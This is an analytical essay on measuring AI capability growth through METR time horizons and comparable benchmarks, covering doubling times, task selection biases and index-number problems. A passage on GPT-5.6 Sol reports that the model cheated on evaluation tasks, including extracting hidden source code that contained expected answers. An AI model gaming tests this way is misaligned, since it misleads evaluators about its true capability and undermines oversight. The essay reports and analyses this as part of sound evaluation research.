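| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The original column starts at 196 days rather than the study's 207 because METR had added newer models by then.

The perfect agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new task set, but combined their original estimates with the new ones for later models, so the three oldest points are the same in both columns. The horizon also doubles about 13 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and lowering GPT-4's horizon by 35% moves it by only about 0.6 of a doubling. A change that small barely affects the seven-year trend but makes a noticeable difference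 over two or three years.

The 131-day figure is the better guide to recent progress on these tasks because it includes only models that METR tested on the new set. The 89-day figure covers only about two years of releases, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. Whether the shorter windows reflect a real change of pace is a separate statistical question.

Later data have changed the estimated doubling times only slightly. Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, shows doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

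ErnestScribbler checked whether uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could change the trend. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short, and the curve would understate progress. Testing this would take data that METR hasn't released.

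### Where the tasks run out

A time horizon estimate is reliable only if it is based on enough tasks near that length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that the original data had only 14 tasks in that range. Because the topics of those tasks were public, a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

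Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. With these added, the upper bound of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded set as nearly saturated, and none of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

A few tasks can change an estimate substantially at this end of the curve, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes with the full set, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose text and solutions are public. Almost all of the difference came from its good results on the five RE-Bench problems. On one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and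 METR thinks the scores are genuine.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart. On the same day it posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

The next month, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold.

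| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The range is so wide because leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest and lowest estimates differ by at least four and a half doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at the 131-day rate. This difference comes from the choice of scoring rule for a single model.

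METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-run trend. That is a sensible way to assess a model that the tasks can't measure, but adding the model to the chart as further evidence for the trend would be circular, because the judgment already relies on the trend.

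### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that the exponential trend continued.

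*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which would be longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1. It also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

The original study found a doubling time of seven months, but both articles state that the original chart showed four, which would make 3.6 months look like a modest speed-up. Four months is close to METR's later figure for models released since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the 131-day and 89-day figures from January, so it isn't evidence of a further speed-up unless it covers a comparable period.

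Models did much worse on the tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What METR says the time horizon does not mean

On its results page and in the January 2026 note, METR has tried to correct several common misreadings of time horizons. The most basic is that a time horizon measures how long a model works on a task. It is based on how long the task takes people, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A large amount of work is also not necessarily a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up.

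Horizons also depend on the kind of work. According to METR's note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. The human times come from people with little background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is better understood as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer than for someone who already knows the project.

People can't safely hand over every task shorter than the 50% horizon, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't say how long a task models can complete that reliably. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work people can automate, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

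Small differences between models mean very little, and very long horizons may not have a clear meaning. Most projects that last months involve other people, but every task in the set is self-contained. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year job alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager. According to the note, there is "no right answer" as to which, because none of METR's tasks involves a conversation with a person.

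## Do other task sets give the same picture?

Other task sets also show AI improving quickly. Most studies that measure progress by task length find that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to six months, close to METR's figures. But their results differ on what any particular model can do and how much harder a long task is than a short one.

### Everyday work, graded by workers

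Mertens and colleagues built a much larger task set than METR's. They drew it from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 first picked out the 11,768 of 18,786 tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned these into short work scenarios, each with all the information needed for a written answer. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers ran the old models directly on the new scenarios, and five models answered each one.

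People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements and needs no edits. About 60% of all the answers scored 7 or higher.

For the backcast, Mertens and colleagues group the best few models available in each quarter, from three in the second quarter of 2024 to ten in the third quarter of 2025. This is looser than using only the best measured model, and the last group includes small models such as GPT-5 mini. The groups' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70% over those 15 months. The gain was 8 to 10 percentage points a year whether the tasks took five minutes or 24 hours. The researchers call this a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which models go from nearly always failing to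 nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length.

This progress looks extraordinarily fast by METR's measure, because the length of task that models completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates, since a doubling time also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On their tasks, it hardly falls. Doubling a task's length lowers the log odds of success by only about 0.08, while going from 60% to 70% success raises them by 0.44, enough to offset more than five doublings in length. On METR's tasks, each doubling lowers the log odds by about 0.6, so the same improvement would offset less than one doubling, and the doubling time would be about 20 months.

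They are right to prefer success rates, as their results for stricter standards show. If an answer has to be better than an average worker's to count as a success, task length doubles every 1.6 months, which makes progress look even faster. But progress seems slower when measured by the failure rate, which then takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the lower standard.

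It isn't clear why task length matters so little. METR's set includes tasks of a few seconds, which might make its curve steeper, but when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the curve stayed almost as steep. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten their own curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the kind of task matters more, because most of METR's tasks have a definite right answer and many of theirs don't. Their format may also remove much of what makes long jobs hard, since each scenario is about 150 words and each answer is at most 700.

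Another backcast with O*NET tasks found faster gains. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had language models write practical exams, answer keys and scoring programs for 149 tasks in finance, management and computing, then gave the exams to 13 old and new models. Models from 2024 averaged 40.5% and those from 2025 averaged 66%. These averages mix leading models with cheaper ones, so they don't show how much the best model improved. The exams also cover only the 7% of tasks in those fields that suited a text-only test, and del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler say the exams still need considerable validation.

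### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI can cover many more models because it mostly relies on existing test results. The edition of the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Each model needs results on at least four benchmarks. A model from 2023 may therefore never have been run on most of the tests that separate the models of 2026, and Epoch AI infers how it compares with them. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest come from outside sources that often use different scaffolds for different models.

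Besides GPT-5's 150 points, the scale has a second fixed point, which is 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. These are some of the models that set a record when they came out, with the values Epoch AI gave them in 2026:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
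| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than before. At that rate, the interval for GPT-4 equals eight months of progress. The index goes back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that values before 2023 are highly uncertain.

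Because the index's units are arbitrary, Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. Readers can use these curves to backcast, for example by looking up GPT-4's index value and finding its expected score on a benchmark released years after the model.

The index can also be converted into time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone* fits a straight line between models' capability scores and the logarithms of their METR horizons, and the line fits well (R² = 0.85). The best models gained 0.55 a year (0.45 to 0.67) in the study's original units. On the fitted line, that corresponds to horizons growing 7.6-fold a year, or doubling about every four months, though the study's main text gives five months. The line puts GPT-5's horizon at about 48 times GPT-4's, compared with 26 times in METR's original figures and 61 times in its January 2026 figures.

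This is weaker support for METR's trend than it looks, because the line comes from METR's own horizons. The index does show that capability rose roughly in a straight line on a wide range of other tests, even though its method doesn't use release dates or human times.

Like METR's, these past values change between editions. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 points in the edition used for the table and 154.0 in another from Epoch AI. According to its publications list, *Our latest work*, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian statistical model in November 2026, partly to estimate uncertainty better.

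### WeirdML and guesses about human time

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the model gets a cloud of points and has to write a program that learns to tell whether some of them form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star. The program has two minutes to run. The benchmark's creator tests each model directly, usually five times per problem, so the old models' results are real measurements.

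The human times are estimates from language models, because the creator couldn't afford to pay people to solve the problems. Four models estimated how long a median AI researcher would take, without AI help, to reach each of five scores on each problem, from 25% to 95%. With these estimates, the 50% time horizon rises from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It doubles every 4.8 months across ten successive record holders (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8). METR's horizons for roughly the same two models are 3.5 minutes and 12 hours.

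The four language models' time estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator also estimated times for three of the problems before looking at the models' answers, and his estimates were about a third of theirs for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. Adjusting all the times to match lowers the horizons to about METR's level, which the creator thinks is probably a coincidence, and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. If the models had overestimated all the times by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but an overestimate that grows with difficulty raises the recent horizons more than the old ones.

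Some independent evidence suggests that the models do overestimate how long tasks take people. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the four models used for WeirdML, how long people would take on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and the estimates were consistently too high.

The results also show that problems of the same estimated length can differ a lot in difficulty for AI. GPT-5's horizon is shorter when the calculation uses only the highest scores than when it uses only the lowest. This may be because reaching 95% on one problem can take a clever idea and very little code, while reaching 50% on another can take a lot of routine code. A person might need the same time for both, but AI has a much bigger advantage on the second.

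### BRIDGE and inferred task lengths

Liu and colleagues' BRIDGE method avoids such guesses by using model results to infer how long tasks take people. They applied it to METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, which cover software repairs, machine-learning competitions, cybersecurity and professional work. The length of tasks that the best models complete 50% of the time doubles about every six months and reaches roughly two hours by late 2025, or about 40 minutes at an 80% success rate.

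The oldest models were not run on the new benchmarks, so their ability is inferred. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have results only on METR's tasks, and the leading models from mid-2025 on have none there. Just six models with results on both connect METR's tasks to SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark that supplies most of the data on recent models.

About half of the possible model-task pairs have a result. Liu and colleagues tested whether this was enough by deleting results at random and refitting the curve. Even with half of the results deleted, the difficulty estimates correlated at 0.97 with the originals. This suggests that random gaps have little effect on the estimates, but the real gaps are not random, because old models are missing from whole benchmarks.

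The choice of benchmarks can also change which model ranks higher. BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's index ranks them the other way round. BRIDGE's only results for Claude Opus 4.5 are from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which Claude models tend to do better than their general capability suggests. Its higher rank in BRIDGE may therefore reflect coding ability more than general ability.

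BRIDGE offers some support for Mertens and colleagues' explanation of their flat curve. Success falls steeply with estimated task length on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, but much more gradually on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. However, an AI judge graded the GDPval answers without seeing a human expert's answers, and inconsistent grading could also flatten the curve.

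### Replaying decisions from real research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a small backcast based on sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments in these sessions where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave several Claude models, some released well before 2026, the record up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

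Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) won 64%. With only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points.

This test doesn't show that Claude now has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic chose moments where it already knew that the researcher's decision could have been better. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the person's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

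The overall win rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of moments. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong decisions would win about 24% overall. It would reach 50% only if about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than the overall win rate, because all the models faced the same moments. Anthropic makes the same point and presents the human choice as a reference point for comparing models.

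Anthropic also repeats the same test each time it releases a model, in which Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up was about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. As Anthropic points out, these numbers depend on how inefficient the original code is, so a test with different code could produce very different speed-ups but the same ranking of models.

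### Levels and speeds compared

The table puts these results next to METR's. Doubling times refer to the length of task completed at a fixed success rate.

| Task set | How old models got their results | Level | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Run, with substitutes and assumed zeros for the oldest | GPT-5: 3.6 hours at 50% | Doubles every 6.4 months since 2019, 4.3 since 2023 |
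| O*NET scenarios, graded by workers | Run | Best models of late 2025: just over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks | 8–10 points a year; doubles every 2.7 months |
| O*NET exams, written by AI | Run | Models of 2025: 66% on average | 26 points from 2024 to 2025 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Mostly inferred from other tests | GPT-5: 150 points | 14 points a year; doubles about every 4 months after conversion |
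| WeirdML | Run, with human times guessed by AI | Claude Opus 4.6: 38 hours at 50% | Doubles every 4.8 months |
| BRIDGE | Inferred for most new tasks | Best model of late 2025: about 2 hours at 50% | Doubles about every 6 months |
| Anthropic's research moments | Run | Claude Mythos Preview: better step in 64% | 13 points in five months |

All of these curves rise, and most of the doubling times are similar. But the studies are not fully independent. The conversion of Epoch AI's index relies on METR's horizons, BRIDGE relies on METR's human times and on METR's results for the oldest models, and WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. The O*NET scenarios overlap least with the other studies, and their doubling time is the outlier.

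Success rates suggest that AI is improving more slowly at everyday work than at software tasks, despite that outlier's short doubling time. If the best model had a 60% chance of completing a software task, a year of progress at METR's rate since 2023 would raise the best model's chance to about 89%. On an everyday task, a year at the rate Mertens and colleagues found would raise it from 60% to about 68%. When a task set has a flat success curve, its doubling time can be very short even though models will keep failing many of the tasks for years.

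Time horizons differ between task sets far more in length than in growth rate. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than five hours, while the best model in BRIDGE has a horizon of about two. If we extend Mertens and colleagues' curve to the point where the best models of late 2025 succeed half the time, the task length is about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. That figure isn't a reliable estimate, because few of their tasks take longer than a week. Still, the differences mean that we can infer very little about a model's horizon on one task set from its horizon on another, even at the same success rate.

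A high score on a capability index also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index.

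## How does the choice of today's tasks shape the curve?

The choice of tasks can change how good past models look, how fast they seem to have improved and when the improvement seems to have happened. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gives chess as an extreme case. Measured on chess, the computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days, though this calculation, by the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and time horizons. Ho also gives an example of the opposite effect, OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. Its tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds. The best AI systems of May 2025 scored little more than 40% on it, although they could complete about half of the software tasks that take people an hour.

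METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude". It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though a commenter on Ho's article, apparently METR's Thomas Kwa, says the rate of increase also varies significantly. Even within one field, how an analyst picks and weights tasks can change the shape of the curve.

### Tasks that today's models find hard

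People who build a test usually favour tasks that the best current models fail, so that the test will still be useful for comparing next year's models. In a backcast, this choice makes all the older models score close to zero, so the curve starts flat and ends steep even if progress was steady.

To see this, suppose that the best model's 50% time horizon doubles every six months without fail, and that success falls with task length as in the earlier worked example (b = 0.6). Three analysts backcast the same models, each with tasks of a single length:

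| Year | 50% horizon | 15-minute tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 23% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 50% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 hour | 77% | 23% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 92% | 50% | 23% |
| 5 | 16 hours | 97% | 77% | 50% |

The analyst with the 16-hour tasks sees yearly gains of 2, 6, 15 and 27 percentage points and might well mistake them for a breakthrough. With the 15-minute tasks, the gains are 27, 27, 15 and 6 points, so AI progress wrongly appears to be slowing.

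The best way to keep the choice of tasks from distorting the curve is to include tasks of widely varying lengths, which is why METR wrote tasks that take a person only a few seconds to measure GPT-2. It also helps to choose the tasks before looking at any model's answers, for example by drawing them from a list of what people in an occupation do.

Keeping only the tasks a particular model failed also biases the comparison against that model, because some failures are bad luck. Suppose today's best model has a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks and last year's model has a 20% chance. An analyst runs today's model once and keeps the 50 or so tasks it fails. If the analyst plots those same runs, today's model scores 0% and last year's scores about 20%. Running today's model again on the remaining tasks would fix this in the example, where all the tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty,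 so the filter also selects tasks that model is unusually bad at, and a rival with different weaknesses will look better than it should.

The opposite bias is to choose tasks that are easy to score. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls this "streetlighting", after the habit of searching where the light is good. It gives the example of testing AI on fine-tuning a small model rather than on coordinating five projects without a clear criterion for success, which is harder to test. Epoch AI therefore listed more than 60 tasks that make up AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and rated how far current AI automates each one. Epoch AI says the ratings are subjective, but readers can still use the list to see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

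### Floors and ceilings

The logistic curve shows how much progress a percentage score hides near 0 and 100%. If a model succeeds at a share p of a set of similar tasks, doubling its horizon raises that share by about

b · p · (1 − p)

When b is 0.6, one doubling adds 15 percentage points to a score of 50%, but only about 3 points to a score of 5% or 95%, and about 0.6 points to a score of 1% or 99%.

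Random error also gets smaller near the ends, but not by as much. With 200 such tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 3.5 points at a score of 50% and 0.7 points at 1%. Converted into time horizons, that is about a quarter of a doubling at 50% and 1.2 doublings at 1%. At METR's 131-day doubling time, one standard error at a score of 1% is equivalent to about five months of progress.

Analysts can straighten the curve by plotting the log odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the percentage. In the table above, the log odds rise by 1.2 every year in all three sets of tasks, so the three analysts would agree. But log odds can't supply information that is missing from the runs. A model that fails all 200 tasks might have a true success rate of 1% or 0.1%, a tenfold difference, and its observed score of zero has no log odds.

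At the top of the scale, the same problem affects the newest model, usually the one people care about most. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, found it "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" around Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon. Adding harder tasks solves this for the newest models but doesn't help separate the old ones, which fail the new tasks too.

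### Counting tasks or counting hours

The earlier five-task example gave each task the same weight, although the longest takes 240 times as long as the shortest. The tasks could instead be weighted by how long they take a human, which is 1,279 minutes in total. Multiplying each task's length by GPT-4's chance of success and adding the results gives about 24 minutes of completed work, or 2% of the total. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 470 minutes, or 37%.

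| Model | Release | Weighted by count | Weighted by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 16% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 71% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4.5 does a little over four times as much of the set as GPT-4 when measured by task count, and 20 times as much when measured by hours. The count-weighted curve rises by about 17 points a year until February 2025 and 28 points a year after that, while the hour-weighted curve goes from 6 points a year to 30. Both curves use the same horizons and success rates, but a reader who saw only the hour-weighted curve would think that something dramatic had happened in early 2025.

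Weighting by count suits someone who sends a model many separate requests and wants to know how many it will complete. Weighting by hours is better for an employer who wants to know how much working time the model could take over, but it lets a few long tasks dominate the result. In the example, the 16-hour task accounts for 75% of the weight, so the hour-weighted backcast mostly measures success on that task. Completing the task 28% of the time also counts as saving 28% of 16 hours, which ignores the time needed to check which attempts failed.

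Real task sets are nearly as lopsided. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, analysed the 96 tasks in METR's January set that take a minute or more and have measured human times. Their median length is about 24 minutes, and only 15 take more than four hours, but those 15 make up 74% of the total task time.

### From a longer horizon to a share of the work

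Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, uses this distribution to estimate how fast AI is automating AI research. The horizon alone isn't enough for this, because an increase from four hours to eight matters a great deal if much of the work is in six-hour tasks, but very little if most of it is in projects that last months.

The calculation makes two simplifications. It treats the horizon as a sharp limit, so that a model can do every shorter task and no longer one, and it assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern in which each doubling of length leaves the same fraction of the hours still to come. If U(h) is the share of all working hours in tasks longer than h, then above some starting length h₀

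U(h) = U(h₀) · (h₀/h)ᵏ

k measures how thin the tail is. U(h) is the share of work that still needs people when the model's horizon is h. Each doubling of the horizon reduces that share by a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Tadepalli's main estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. At a doubling time of 131 days, which he takes from METR, about 8% of the work that people must do today would still need them a year later.

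That would be astonishingly fast, but it depends heavily on k, and k depends on which tasks go into the estimate:

| Tasks used to estimate the tail | Number of tasks | k | Remaining work automated per doubling | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's, over 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% | 37% |
| METR's, over 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% | 24% |
| METR's, over 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% | 8% |
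| Open-source issues, over 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 73% | 3% |

The open-source issues come from a study in which 16 experienced developers worked on their own projects. METR asked them for issues that would take at most two hours, so they split up or left out longer ones, which makes the tail look thin. METR's own tasks have the same problem to a lesser degree, because none of those measured took people more than 18.5 hours. If real AI research includes projects of several months, the true k is probably lower than 1.31 and automation will probably be slower.

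Tadepalli also reports a k of 1.34 for GDPval, the benchmark of professional work, whose longest task takes 605 hours. This is close to the 1.31 for METR's tasks over four hours, but he warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because the GDPval figure counts tasks instead of hours. For an exact Pareto distribution, switching from counts to hours lowers k by one, since longer tasks each contribute more hours. GDPval's k would then be about 0.34, and each doubling of the horizon would automate only about 21% of the remaining work. The same conversion lowers METR's count-based k from 1.74 to 0.74, well below the 1.31 calculated from hours. The two METR figures should match if the tail is Pareto, and a likely reason they don't is that the tail stops at 18.5 hours.

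A simpler check also suggests that 1.31 is somewhat high. Tasks over four hours account for 74% of the hours in METR's measured tasks, and tasks over eight hours account for 37%, so the first doubling, from four to eight hours, removes half of the remaining work instead of the 60% that 1.31 implies. AI laboratories may have better data. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but it has published only the totals.

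### Old baskets and new baskets

Economists have dealt with a similar problem, called the index-number problem, since the nineteenth century. Statistical offices measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods, but what people buy changes over time. The Laspeyres index uses the basket from the earlier date, and the Paasche index uses the basket from the later date. The two usually give different inflation rates for the same prices, and there is no neutral basket that would resolve the difference.

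With AI, the basket is the mix of tasks. Suppose a software company gives its models only two kinds of work, fixing clearly described bugs and running open-ended experiments. Bug fixes made up 80% of its requests when it used the old model, but experiments make up 80% now that it has the new one.

| | Bugs | Experiments | Old basket (80% bugs) | New basket (80% experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
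| Old model | 60% | 5% | 49% | 16% |
| New model | 90% | 50% | 82% | 58% |

Between the same two models, success rises by 33 points on the old basket, to 1.7 times its former level, and by 42 points on the new basket, to 3.6 times its former level. The improvement therefore looks larger on the new basket. Counting failures reverses that conclusion, because they fall by almost two-thirds on the old basket and by only half on the new one.

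A backcast uses today's tasks, so it resembles the Paasche index. If people add tasks to their work when models first become able to do them, the new basket is full of the tasks on which models improved the most, and the backcast tends to show more progress in success rates than the old basket would. The bias can also go the other way, for example when the new basket consists mainly of tasks that even the latest model fails.

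When METR expanded its basket of tasks in January 2026, the measured ratio between the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and the first GPT-4 rose from about 54 to 91. When two baskets give different price indexes, economists often take the geometric mean, as Irving Fisher recommended. For AI, publishing both results is more informative, because the difference between them shows how much measured progress depends on the tasks.

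By the table's figures, the company would have recorded the old model succeeding on 49% of the old requests and the new model on 58% of the new ones. This nine-point gain is much smaller than the gain on either fixed basket, because the company started asking for harder things.

### When researchers choose the tasks

Records of this last kind include OpenAI's success rates for its own researchers' requests, which rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026. OpenAI explained in its September report that it gets such figures from an AI classifier, which reads the sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, so these records, like most benchmarks, favour work whose result somebody can check. OpenAI also reported that higher-level and longer tasks make up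 a growing share of delegated work.

The mix of tasks affects the curve because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August to October rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

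According to the September report, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent use in January, and technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, had grown notably by August. If a tenth of all requests moved from serving code to monitoring, the average would rise by about five points with no improvement in the model. Producing the whole 23-point rise this way would require 43% of all requests to make the same move, which seems too many. So the models probably improved, but it is unclear by how much, especially as a shift towards more ambitious requests would hide some of the improvement.

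OpenAI could estimate this more precisely without rerunning anything, by calculating each month's success rate for each kind of work, then averaging those rates once with March's mix and once with October's. This would still miss changes within a category, such as researchers learning which monitoring jobs an agent handles well. Replaying old requests on the new model would be better, though many of those requests depend on code and data that have since changed.

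### Why are benchmark horizons longer than those in company work?

The same records give much shorter time horizons than benchmarks do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam gives an 80% horizon of about nine minutes inside Google, in addition to the 16-minute figure for OpenAI described earlier. He converts scores on Epoch AI's index into benchmark horizons using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of a rapid AI takeoff, overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

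Naam's multiples imply benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours. He inferred these from an index, and METR has not measured them. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, the gap with OpenAI's work would be about 15-fold, although this compares different companies' models.

Naam writes that his upward adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools doesn't change his overall conclusions much. OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks allow a rough check. The table assumes that some share of the requests were impossible for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, and it gives horizons for the possible ones. Each horizon comes from a logistic curve through the two rates, with each rate placed at the geometric midpoint of its time range.

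| Impossible requests | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

With no adjustment, the curve happens to give Naam's 16 minutes. Even if a fifth of the requests were impossible, a nine-hour benchmark horizon would still be 12 times as long as the real one, so he is right that a large gap remains. His argument about growth is less secure, because assuming that a modest share of requests were impossible changes the result from almost no progress to a doubling time of six months. The choice of an 80% standard also matters. With no adjustment, the 50% horizon on the same curve rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months, close to METR's 4.3. These figures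 are extrapolated from two rates per month, and the 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far below the two-hour minimum.

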